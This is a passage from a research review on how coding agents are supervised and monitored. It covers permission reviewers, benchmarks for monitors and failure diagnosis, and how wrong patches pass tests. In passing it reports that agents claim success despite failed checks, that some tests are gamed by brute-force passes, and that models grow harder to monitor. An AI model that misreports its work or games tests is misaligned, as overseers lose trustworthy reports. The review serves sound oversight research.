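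A supervisor can also bring in the developer instead of advising the agent, but it then has to decide when to interrupt. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two only when something was risky or unexpected. The engineers' most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous.

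These preferences vary between people and change as trust grows, so Shukla and colleagues built a coding agent, Hedwig, that learns when to ask. Fixed rules come first and can forbid an action outright. For other actions, a small statistical model estimates from the developer's past decisions whether the action can go ahead:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃)))

The 13 values of x describe the proposed action, including its size, whether it affects security and how often the developer has refused similar ones. The weights w and the constant b start as the designers' estimates, and Hedwig adjusts them after each decision. If the score is above 0.90, the action goes ahead silently. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it goes ahead but Hedwig marks it for later inspection. Below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks the developer. So if the developer refuses three changes to a file, Hedwig is more likely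 to ask about the next change to it, and after a series of approvals it is less likely to ask.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with simulated developers on two small tasks involving 11 file changes. A judge model classified four of the changes as ones a cautious developer would want to review. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, which had the cautious developer's preferences as written instructions, asked about two of the four. According to the judge, a permissive developer needed no questions, but Hedwig still asked four times, while Claude Code never asked.

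Each setting had only one run, and Hedwig had already trained on a simulated history of decisions. No real developers took part. The test shows that Hedwig's questions can adapt to a person's history, but not whether developers would find them useful or whether the code would improve.

### Approving single actions

Coding agents also ask for permission before certain actions, and developers often give it with little thought. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among careful code reviewers, the figure was 61%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. In an experiment for the company, however, 1,053 paid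 testers each received one clearly dangerous request, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline suggests that people stop reading requests when an agent asks too often.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a second model that reviews such actions in the developer's place. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, Claude Code's auto mode lets most file reads and ordinary edits in the project folder go ahead without review, but sends most other actions, such as many shell commands, to the reviewing model before they run. The Codex reviewer checks only actions that need permission to go beyond the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* page. When either reviewer refuses an action, the agent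 receives a reason (in Claude Code, usually just the name of the rule) and can look for a safer way or ask the developer. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Codex reviewer approved about 99% of requests inside OpenAI, and that the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals. Both reviewers look for serious harm, such as lost data or leaked secrets, and not for programming mistakes, so an ordinary edit that puts a bug fix in the wrong place would go through without review.

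## Tasks and metrics for testing supervisors

Researchers test a supervisor by measuring whether the coding agent does better with it, or by comparing its judgements with answers that people have checked. The two methods can give different results. A supervisor can recognise a failing run and still give advice that makes it worse. It can also raise the resolve rate by reminding the agent to submit, without identifying any mistakes.

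### Measuring the agent's work

The gain in resolve rate is the agent's resolve rate with the supervisor minus its rate without one. It is the most direct measure because hidden tests decide each result, but it combines rescued and broken runs into one net figure. It can also hide a change in how runs end. With the best small supervisor that Gandhi and colleagues trained for it, Qwen3-32B submitted a patch in 69.2% of its runs, down from 74.8%, but it resolved 14.4% of the tasks, up from 8.8%. The 5.6-point gain doesn't show that the agent submitted fewer patches or that those patches were better.

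A second measure relates success to the amount of text the models process:

tasks resolved per million tokens = resolve rate / average tokens per task, in millions

For Gemini 2.5 Flash in the Moatless scaffold, Wang and colleagues' figures give 0.75 without a supervisor, 0.83 with Cadence and 0.69 with LivePlan. LivePlan scores lower on this measure than no supervisor, although it raised the resolve rate from 24.00% to 35.33%. The additional tasks it helped resolve were probably harder and took more tokens. An agent can score very well on this measure by giving up quickly on difficult tasks.

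Token counts also don't reflect price differences between models. Gandhi and colleagues price a million input tokens at $5.50 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.05 for Qwen3-8B, a factor of 110. They therefore report cost per task, the average combined cost of the agent and the supervisor at market prices. This figure changes when prices change, and it falls if the agent abandons hard tasks early.

The number of steps is a poor measure of cost. On SWE-bench Pro, Liu and colleagues found that LivePlan shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's average run from 75 steps to 47, but the agent's cost rose from $0.78 to $0.98 per task, and the advisor added $0.06. The agent also resolved more than twice as many tasks, so the cost per resolved task fell from about $5.90 to $3.70.

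The loop rate is the share of runs in which the agent gets stuck repeating itself. Gandhi and colleagues count a run as stuck if it contains the same command in three consecutive steps, which misses agents that alternate between two useless commands. A lower loop rate also doesn't guarantee better work. The untrained 4B supervisor cut GPT-OSS-120B's loop rate from 5.8% to 0.8%, but the resolve rate fell from 20.4% to 16.8%. With o3-mini and the trained 8B supervisor, the loop rate rose from 0% to 1.2%, but the resolve rate rose from 19.0% to 29.4%. Wink's recovery measure has the same weakness.

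### Comparing runs on the same tasks

Some tasks are far harder than others, so researchers run the agent with and without the supervisor on the same tasks and compare the results one by one. The usual tool is McNemar's test, the coin-flip comparison that Wang and colleagues used for Cadence. If b is the number of tasks that only the supervised agent resolved and c the number that only the unsupervised agent resolved, the exact version of the test gives the p-value

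p = 2 × P(at least b heads in b + c flips), when b is larger than c

With MiniMax-M2.5 on SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan rescued 21 runs and broke 7 (p ≈ 0.013). The advisor that checked every five steps rescued 22 and broke 17 (p ≈ 0.52), so its small gain could easily be luck. These p-values come from pairing runs on the same task. An unpaired test of LivePlan's overall resolve rate (57.95%) against the unsupervised rate (52.50%) would give p ≈ 0.21, which might lead someone to dismiss the gain.

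Gandhi and colleagues report that GLM-4.7-Flash gained 16.0 points (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 19.9) and Qwen3-32B gained 5.6 (2.8 to 8.4). To reduce the role of chance, they gave each supervised run the same steps as the unsupervised run up to the first inspection. Otherwise, a trivial early difference, such as reading lines 50–100 of a file instead of 100–150, can send two runs in different directions before the supervisor has done anything. The runs can still diverge by chance after that point.

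If several supervisors share one unsupervised run as their baseline and that run was unlucky, all of them will look better than they are, even with pairing.

### Repeating the unsupervised run

Liu and colleagues addressed this problem by running each agent on SWE-bench Pro a second time without a supervisor. They then compared the methods only on tasks where both unsupervised runs had the same result:

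| Agent | Tasks kept | No supervisor | Advisor every five steps | LivePlan | LivePlan's gain on these tasks | LivePlan's gain on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 222 | 19.82% | 23.87% | 27.03% | 7.21 points | 12.33 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 213 | 8.92% | 18.31% | 18.78% | 9.86 points | 15.24 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 234 | 52.99% | 54.27% | 56.41% | 3.42 points | 5.45 points |

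LivePlan remained the best method for all three agents. Liu and colleagues describe its advantage as comparable to the one in the full study, but the gains are 35% to 42% smaller. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, LivePlan beat the five-step advisor by only one task. On SWE-bench Verified, they repeated the runs only for DeepSeek-V3, and the gain shrank less, from 11.20 points on all tasks to 9.98.

The check also introduces a bias. Two equal results don't prove that a third would be the same, although Liu and colleagues call the remaining tasks deterministic. If an agent has a 20% chance of resolving each of 100 tasks, it will on average fail twice on 64 of them and succeed twice on 4. The check then keeps 68 tasks, of which the baseline has resolved 4. A third unsupervised run would resolve about 14 of the 68, so a supervisor that did nothing would appear to gain about ten tasks.

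The error reverses on tasks that the agent usually resolves, where a useless supervisor appears to do harm. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fail most tasks in SWE-bench Pro, so the check probably overstates their supervisors' benefit somewhat. This could explain some of the 3.76 points that Gemini 2.5 Flash gained on these tasks from stock messages alone. MiniMax-M2.5 succeeds about half the time, so the two errors should roughly cancel, and it gained nothing from stock messages.

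Liu and colleagues offer a further argument that LivePlan's gains are more than luck. They compared the strings of work phases from the supervised and unsupervised runs on each task:

similarity = 2 × (length of the longest shared sequence) / (combined length of both strings)

The shared letters must appear in the same order but need not be adjacent. NNNRPV and NNPV share NNPV, so their similarity is 2 × 4 / 10 = 0.8. Before the first intervention, the similarity was often between 0.8 and 0.9. Over whole runs it was lower, and Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the intervention. But any two runs have more time to diverge over their full length. Comparing two unsupervised runs in the same way would show how much of the drop occurs without an intervention.

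They recommend that future studies run each task repeatedly with and without the supervisor to estimate how much supervision changes the probability of success. If an agent resolves a task in two of ten runs alone and in six of ten with supervision, the estimated effect on that task is 40 percentage points. This avoids the bias in selecting stable tasks, but ten runs per condition cost ten times as much as one.

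### Decisions that a monitor should notice

Testing a supervisor's judgements requires cases where the right answer is known. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues) presents AgentMonBench, a benchmark from October 2026 with three sets of 100 examples. Each example contains one or more decisions that a user would want to check. The supervisor has to find these decisions and point to the evidence.

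Two of the sets start from software tasks that come with a detailed specification, a finished repository and working tests. For SpecGAP, which covers decisions the instructions left open, Sun and colleagues deleted four or five requirements from each specification and left the code unchanged. The monitor has to find behaviour that the code implements but the specification no longer mentions. One deleted requirement was a rule for scoring unanswered questions, and the choice of rule can reverse a ranking of models.

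SilentSwap covers departures from documented behaviour that tests do not detect. The document stays the same, but five behaviours in the code are changed. In one case, the program accepts answers with a similar meaning where the document requires an exact match. The project's own tests pass before and after each change. To confirm that each change is real, Sun and colleagues wrote a test that passes on the original code and fails on the changed code. To rule out a failure caused by another change, they also required the test to pass with only the other four changes present and to fail with all five.

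FeedbackTrace uses real Python sessions in which a developer objected to something the agent did. The monitor reads the session up to just before the objection and has to name the decision the developer objected to, such as a clean-up that could delete saved data. Sun and colleagues kept a session only if they found no other decision of this kind in it. FeedbackTrace is the only set that shows the monitor an agent's run, so it comes closest to supervision.

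Language models drafted much of the material, and people checked it. In a second, independent review, the reviewers agreed on 92.4% of the SpecGAP items, 93.6% of the SilentSwap items and 93 of the 100 FeedbackTrace sessions.

### AgentMonBench's metrics and scores

For SpecGAP, the main metric balances finding the deleted requirements against raising irrelevant points. Each correct finding earns 1 and each partly correct one earns 0.5. If w is the total, then

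precision = w / number of findings

recall = w / number of deleted requirements

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the document lacks five requirements, and the monitor reports four findings, of which two are right, one is partly right and one is wrong. Then w is 2.5, precision is 0.625, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.56.

SilentSwap's measure of understanding is stricter. A monitor earns 1 for describing all five changes correctly, 0.5 for four and 0 for three or fewer. On FeedbackTrace, a monitor earns 1 for naming the same decision as the reference answer and 0.5 for a partial match. Two language models grade these answers, and Sun and colleagues average the two scores. A program calculates the evidence hit rate, the share of sessions in which the monitor cites at least one of the right passages or tool calls.

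Sun and colleagues tested eight models. These are the scores of five of them with the original material as input:

| Monitor | SpecGAP, F1 | SilentSwap, changes understood | FeedbackTrace, decision named | FeedbackTrace, evidence hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 | 0.690 | 0.420 | 0.550 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 | 0.678 | 0.443 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 | 0.598 | 0.480 | 0.550 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 | 0.223 | 0.378 | 0.480 |
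| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 | 0.135 | 0.258 | 0.340 |

These scores probably understate what current models can do. Sun and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for six of the eight models and set it to low for the other two, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which lead on SpecGAP and SilentSwap.

In another respect, the tasks are easier than real supervision. The prompt tells the monitor that a SilentSwap repository contains exactly five changes and that every FeedbackTrace session contains a decision worth raising. A supervisor watching a live run isn't given this information, and at most steps it may be right to say nothing. The main FeedbackTrace scores therefore don't measure how often a monitor would interrupt needlessly, which Sun and colleagues test separately. Each FeedbackTrace session also stops just before the objection, so the monitor never has to decide when to look.

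Averaged over three models, the evidence hit rate fell from 0.667 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.422 in the longest third, where the typical input had about 86,000 tokens. Sun and colleagues wrote a program that groups each request with its actions and replies before the monitor reads the session, which raised the hit rate of all eight models by 0.03 to 0.12. However, reorganising a record cannot add what the agent never wrote down. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so their written reasoning is a less complete guide to what they do.

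### Labelling defects in a run

AgentMonBench is about what the agent decided, whereas *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba, concentrates on how the agent worked. It defines 11 defects and tests whether a program can detect them in 200 recorded runs. Half of the runs come from SWE-bench Verified, and the others from benchmarks of command-line and Android work. Two people labelled each run independently, and a third resolved disagreements where necessary.

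| Group | Defects, with the detector's F1 score |
|---|---|
| Context management | Ghost context (0.85), oversized rules (0.80), context window thrashing (0.79) |
| Tool use | Duplicate step (0.85), dead step (0.82), long chain (0.81), tool call chain (0.77) |
| Workflow | Context coupling (0.61), wrapper workflow (0.59) |
| Tools available | Inconsistent tool interface (0.75), weak tool (0.53) |

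Ghost context is outdated text that stays in the prompt and takes up space. Thrashing is when the agent repeatedly loads large amounts of information and discards it before using it. A duplicate step is a tool call very similar to an earlier one, made when nothing important has changed in between. ProcCtrlBench exempts cases such as rerunning a test after an edit, because the detectors raised more false alarms without these exemptions.

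The detector for duplicate steps had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.85. The detector for weak tools had a precision of only 0.55, so nearly half of its flags were wrong. The detectors do best on defects that leave an obvious mark in the record and worst on those that depend on the structure of the whole workflow.

These scores may be somewhat too high, because He and colleagues adjusted the detectors on 80 of the 200 runs and then appear to have calculated the published scores on all 200.

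They also convert the detectors' raw scores into probabilities. If a detector is well calibrated, about 70% of the runs it gives a 70% risk should have the defect. The average gap between predicted and actual frequency fell from 0.227 with simple thresholds to 0.138 with the converted scores. A supervisor could use these probabilities to decide whether to intervene, since false alarms are more harmful for some defects than for others.

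ProcCtrlBench was built to grade coding agents. Along with defects, it scores whether a person could follow a run, interrupt it, correct it, undo its effects and take back control. It also reports the rate of "fragile success", which seems to mean reaching the goal through a poorly controlled process. The rate ranged from 10.8% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 20.2% for OpenCode with Qwen3 Coder Plus.

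Someone could test a supervisor on the same runs by comparing its warnings with the human labels. However, a label that applies to the whole run doesn't measure whether a warning came in time. Also, none of the 11 defects is a wrong fix, so the run with the faulty patch for Django issue 11179 could have received a report of no defects.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A more demanding test requires the supervisor to identify the exact step at which a failed run went wrong. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected 170 failed runs in *AgentRx*. Their annotators first marked every failure in a run, including those the agent later corrected. They then picked the critical failure step, the earliest failure in the chain of causes from which the agent did not recover. Three annotators labelled 30 of the runs separately and agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.89, where 1 is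 perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Annotation took more than 20 minutes per run on average.

The definition can change which step is blamed. In one run from an earlier collection, Who&When, the original annotators blamed a step that the agent recovered from by switching tools. Barke and colleagues instead blame a later step, where the agent invented a file path and never recovered.

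The paper's automatic method, also called AgentRx, writes checks from the tools' descriptions, any rules for the task and the run so far. In a shopping task, for example, the agent reported that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a check that recounted the options in the tool's output and found a different number. A language model then reads the complete run and the list of failed checks, and names the critical step.

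Barke and colleagues report the share of runs in which AgentRx names exactly the right step, and the share in which it comes within one, three or five steps. On average, AgentRx located the step 75% more accurately than earlier methods in relative terms; for example, a rise from 20% to 35% would be a 75% improvement. The looser measures need careful interpretation because the runs vary so much in length. Of the 170 runs, 42 come from a system for diagnosing cloud faults and have a median length of three steps. In a three-step run, every possible answer is within three steps of the right one.

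Relatively few of the 170 runs involve writing software. *TRAIL* (2025) covers coding better because some of its runs are attempts at SWE-bench tasks. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), TRAIL contains 148 runs with 841 labelled errors in more than 20 categories. Each label gives the error's location, the evidence for it and its impact (low, medium or high). The average run has between five and six errors, so TRAIL tests whether a model can find every error in a run, whereas AgentRx tests only whether it can find the decisive failure.

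Both benchmarks supply more information than a live supervisor has. The annotators need to know how a run ended to tell that the agent never recovered. AgentRx's checks use only the run up to the current step and could work live, but the model that makes the final choice has access to the whole run and the information that it failed. A developer could still use the labels to measure how many steps pass between the critical failure and a supervisor's first relevant warning.

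*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that some runs in its data contain several plausible points of failure, so a run may have no single right answer even with hindsight. When GPT-5.1 disagreed with the annotators, it often named a later step in the same chain of events, such as the final check or the submission.

### How later steps change the verdict

He and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProcCtrlBench, examine this tendency to blame late steps in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (August 2026). They argue that a judge who reads the whole run answers a different question from the one most people have in mind, which is whether a step caused the result. Testing that requires keeping everything before the step fixed, changing the step and observing what follows.

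They tried to measure this directly on tasks in which the agent only has to find the files that need fixing. Their replay method restores a run to a chosen point and lets the agent continue from there eight times. The average result estimates the value of the run at that point:

vₜ = average result of the continuations after step t

contribution of step t = vₜ − vₜ₋₁

If the continuations started before a search find half of the right files on average, and those started after it find three quarters, the search contributed 0.25. When the agent takes the same next action every time, He and colleagues substitute another action, as Li and colleagues do when they train an agent by replay.

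In practice, the method could not identify the steps that mattered. When He and colleagues estimated 190 effects from 1,901 continuations, which took 12.7 hours, only 5.3% of the effects reached the usual threshold for significance, about as many as chance would produce. None remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The variation between continuations depended mainly on the agent's task, and the position of the step and the type of tool explained almost none of it.

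They had more success in showing how a judge's verdict depends on what it can see. Their argument rests on collider bias, a mistake that arises when someone explains a cause by looking at one of its later effects. Suppose that at step 4 of each of 100 runs, an agent chooses at random between a broad and a narrow search. Half the tasks are hard, and the agent fails exactly those, whichever search it chose. At step 9, it searches again if the task is hard or if its first search was narrow.

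Over all 100 runs, half of the broad searches and half of the narrow ones end in failure, so the choice makes no difference. Among the runs with a second search, however, all 25 that began with a broad search failed, compared with 25 of the 50 that began with a narrow one, so the broad search looks harmful. The second search is a collider because it depends on both the choice at step 4 and the hidden difficulty of the task. A judge who takes step 9 into account when assessing step 4 can confuse the effect of the choice with the effect of the task's difficulty.

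To test for this, He and colleagues gave the same judge the same instructions and changed only whether it could see the steps after the one it was scoring. When it could see them, the judge blamed a later step than it did without them in 59 of 70 runs, and the same step in 10. The average shift was 0.537 of the run's length, or about 11 steps in a run of 20. Two other judge models shifted in the same direction on a smaller set of runs.

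The judge that saw everything also preferred steps obviously connected to the answer. In 90.0% of cases, it chose a step that opened or revealed a file that needed fixing, although only 41.3% of all steps did so. One of the other two judges did not clearly show this preference.

He and colleagues conclude that such judges measure how relevant a step looks in hindsight, not how much it contributed to the result. Their evidence supports the claim about apparent relevance better than the claim about contribution. Replay never established which steps caused the failures, so the judge's error rate is unknown. The shift toward later steps is consistent with collider bias, but a simple preference for steps close to the outcome could also produce it. Finding files is also only the first part of a repair, and a single bad edit may have a larger effect that is easier to measure.

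The shift matters for anyone who uses a judge's verdicts to train or test a supervisor. If the judge has read the whole run, its labels may mark the point where a failure became obvious, and a supervisor that learns from them may warn the agent too late. Hiding the later steps from the judge would at least give it the same information as the supervisor.

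## Supervision during the run compared with end-of-task tests

Even after a run has ended, it is hard to say which step ruined it. End-of-task tests don't require identifying that step, because they run the finished code and check what it does. Their results come too late to save the run, but a developer considering paying for a supervisor should still compare it with tests and other checks on finished work, such as a review of the patch or a second attempt.

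### What tests do well

Once someone has written the tests, scoring a patch takes only computing time. The result depends on what the code does, regardless of what the agent claims, and rarely changes when the tests are rerun. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran two sets of tests three times on each patch in their sample. They seem to have dropped only one patch for inconsistent results, and the 90 they kept gave the same result every time.

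End-of-task tests can, however, fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's code. *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (Hayashi, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in its runs on SWE-bench Verified, the tests for four tasks sometimes failed because a website they contacted was unavailable. Some other tests rejected even the developers' own fix until Hayashi and colleagues corrected the set-up.

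Research on supervisors depends on tests too. A supervisor may be wrong when it judges that a run is back on track, so Liu and colleagues, Gandhi and colleagues, and the Cadence paper all used hidden tests to measure whether supervision helped. Any fault in those tests therefore affects the evidence for supervision.

### Wrong patches that pass

Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check their own fixes. An agent may write a different fix that fails in cases the developers never thought to test. AgentMonBench's altered programs, which still pass their projects' tests, are deliberate examples of this weakness.

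SWE-ABS measured how often incorrect patches pass a benchmark's tests by generating stronger tests from the official fixes. Shen and colleagues report that 39 agents had produced 14,446 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified, and that the stronger tests rejected 2,682 of them (18.6%). If every rejection were justified, an agent with a resolve rate of 80% and this average rejection rate would have solved about 65% of the tasks.

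But some of the stronger tests are too strict. Shen and colleagues sampled 60 passing patches that SWE-ABS rejected and 30 that it accepted, all for Django, and rechecked the labels. They judged that eight of the 60 rejected patches were correct. In seven cases, the test required a detail that was not in the issue, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. In the eighth, the test itself was broken. They also found that three of the 30 accepted patches were wrong.

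That left 55 wrong patches. For 32 of them, a model compared the failing test with the issue and judged that the issue may not require the tested behaviour. If the sample is typical, only 6% or 7% of passing patches clearly fail to do what the issue requires. The 18.6% figure also includes many patches that differ from the official fix in ways a user might or might not care about.

### Patches that maintainers would turn down

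A patch can also solve the issue and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. In March 2026, the research group METR compared test results with the judgement of four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. Without knowing who or what had written a patch, the maintainers either accepted it or asked for changes.

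Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68%. METR uses this figure to correct for strict or inconsistent reviewing:

adjusted merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

If maintainers would merge a model's patch for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores, and the unadjusted rates were 34.9 points below. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

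Many of the rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others had more serious faults, such as breaking other code or failing to solve the issue. The mix of faults differed between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of the additional passing patches were rejected for code quality, so the share of mergeable patches hardly rose.

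The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems. The comparison also favors the agents in one way, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although a real project would often require tests.

A supervisor could remind an agent of a project's conventions, but a study that counts only resolved tasks wouldn't measure that benefit. Such a study can also overstate the benefit of supervision. With LivePlan, MiniMax-M2.5 resolved a net 14 more tasks on SWE-bench Pro. If maintainers rejected half of those patches, the gain would be about seven usable patches. Liu and colleagues didn't ask maintainers to review the patches, so the number of usable ones is unknown.

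### Passes reached by a poor route

In *AgentLens* (May 2026), Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues looked at how agents had arrived at a passing patch. They took 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, of which 1,136 had passed. For each run, they merged other passing runs on the same task into a tree, in which every branch is one way of reaching a solution. A program then compared the run with the tree and calculated a score between 0 and 100:

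q = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × completeness + 0.12 × workflow + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

Coverage is the share of the best-matching branch's steps that the run also took. Coherence is high when the agent moves from exploring to editing to checking, and low when it backtracks or retries blindly. Completeness, workflow and alignment compare the run's phases and order of work with the tree. The outcome is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A passing run is "Ideal" if it scores 70 or more, "Solid" from 47 to just under 70, and a "Lucky Pass" below 47.

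By this measure, 20.2% of the passing runs were Ideal, 69.1% were Solid and 10.7% were Lucky. The Lucky share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Sahoo and colleagues divided the 122 Lucky Passes into five groups:

| Group | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent made repeated, disorganised attempts until one passed |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Gaps in the tests let a partial fix through |
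| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent submitted quickly without checking its fix |
| Different but valid | 15 | The agent took an unusual route to a solution |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent searched for a long time without focus |

The 10.7% depends heavily on how the score works. Sahoo and colleagues took the cut-off of 47 from a different formula, which they had tuned to separate passes from failures. About two thirds of q measures how closely a run resembles other successful runs, so an agent with an original solution can score badly. The 15 runs in the "different but valid" group look like scoring mistakes of this kind. Only the 41 incomplete implementations, 3.6% of all passing runs, suggest a fault in the patch itself, and Sahoo and colleagues did not confirm those faults with stronger tests.

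A working patch is enough for someone who only needs the bug fixed, even if the agent found it by brute force. How the agent reached the patch matters more to someone who pays for the steps, lets an agent work where mistakes are hard to undo, or trains another agent on the record. Faults in the agent's process are also the easiest for supervision to reduce. LivePlan would block a submission that skipped validation, and would react to loops long before the tests ran.

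A separate benchmark, also called *AgentLens* (July 2026), comes from Explyt, a company that makes a coding agent. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues tested each agent on 16 Java programming scenarios, once with a neutral simulated user and once with a rude one. They combined formal checks, such as tests, with a judge model's scores for the result, instruction following, avoidable mistakes, tool use and pleasantness.

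The two kinds of assessment ranked agents differently. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed the formal checks in 90.6% of its runs, the highest share, but scored only 70.1 out of 100 overall. Explyt's own agent with Opus 4.7 passed them in 81.2% but had the highest overall score, 81.5. The judge noted faults that a pass would hide, such as an agent reporting success although its own checks had failed.

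These two agents differ by only three runs out of 32 on formal checks, however, and results varied a lot. When Podivilov and colleagues ran one mid-range agent five times, it passed 15 of the 32 in every round, failed one in every round, and gave mixed results on the other 16. The judges also disagreed. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs of runs by agents built on those two models, and picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18%, each preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5%, each preferred the agent from the other's family. A supervisor could have the same bias when it shares a model family with the agent.

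### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified, advised developers in February 2026 to use SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. Contamination here means that models had seen the tasks and their solutions in training.

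OpenAI looked for faulty tests by auditing the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that rejected working solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

METR found far fewer wrongful failures than OpenAI did. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The two results probably differ because OpenAI looked only at tasks that strong models had failed. A weak agent fails mostly because its code is wrong. As agents improve, they solve the fair tasks, and faulty tests cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

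Claude Fable 5's score of 95.0% on Verified is hard to explain without contamination or luck. If 16% of the tasks still had faulty tests, the model must have passed faulty tests on at least 11% of all tasks, perhaps by reproducing details missing from the issue. Some of the tests may also have been easier to pass than the audit suggests, or may have been repaired since.

The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, also has problems. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Broken tasks tend to make supervision look less useful than it is. If no agent can pass 30% of the tasks, a supervisor that helps an agent solve ten more of every hundred working tasks will appear to add only about seven per hundred.

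Contamination can inflate the agent's benchmark score, because a supervisor that remembers the official fix can pass it on, and the agent would get no such help with a new bug. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by including SWE-bench Pro, whereas Cadence was tested on the older SWE-bench Lite. A supervisor that remembers the fix can still judge badly. Shen and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 was more likely to accept a wrong patch when it could recall the official fix.

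### Reviewing the finished patch

Developers often add a second model that reviews the finished patch. The reviewer's job is easier than a supervisor's in one way, because it does not have to guess what the agent will do next. Shen and colleagues tested how well this works by having Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each review the 90 Django patches at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The reviewers could read the project, run commands and write their own tests, but had no access to the internet, the hidden tests or the official fix.

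More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches:

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers rejected 41% of wrong patches and 9% of correct ones. If 1,000 patches pass a project's tests and 167 of them are wrong, the share SWE-ABS found for Django, a reviewer with these average rates would accept about 98 wrong patches and 762 correct ones, and reject 71 correct ones. The share of wrong patches among those accepted would fall from 16.7% to 11.4%.

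That benefit is modest, but the reviews were cheap, averaging about 9 cents with Opus and half a cent with Haiku across the three effort levels. When a reviewer rejected a wrong patch, it usually named the defect that the stronger test had exposed, so the agent would have had a specific problem to fix. The patches were unusually hard to judge because every one had already passed a set of tests. Reviewers would probably catch a larger share of agents' cruder mistakes.

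Finding a fault is only useful if the agent then repairs it. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent wrote a patch without running tests, then reviewed and revised it using a prepared guide. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 405 patches passed both before and after the review and 85 failed both times, so the review changed the result of at most ten tasks. The agent rewrote 86 of the 405 passing patches, and some of those edits may have corrected faults that the tests did not cover.

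In a smaller comparison on 44 selected tasks, the agent resolved 33 with no review, 33 with a guided review and 32 with an ordinary one. The ordinary review took 597 seconds on average and the guided one 828. These reviews began from the agent's conversation, so they may have repeated its assumptions. A stronger reviewer, or one that starts without that conversation, might do better.

### Choosing among finished attempts

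Since an agent's result varies from one attempt to the next, a developer can run it several times and let a model pick the best attempt. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model for this purpose. It reads a whole run and answers yes or no to whether the agent resolved the issue. The score comes from the probabilities it gives to the two answers:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

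If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The training labels came from test results, so the model can learn to predict a pass but has no direct way of learning about anything the tests don't check.

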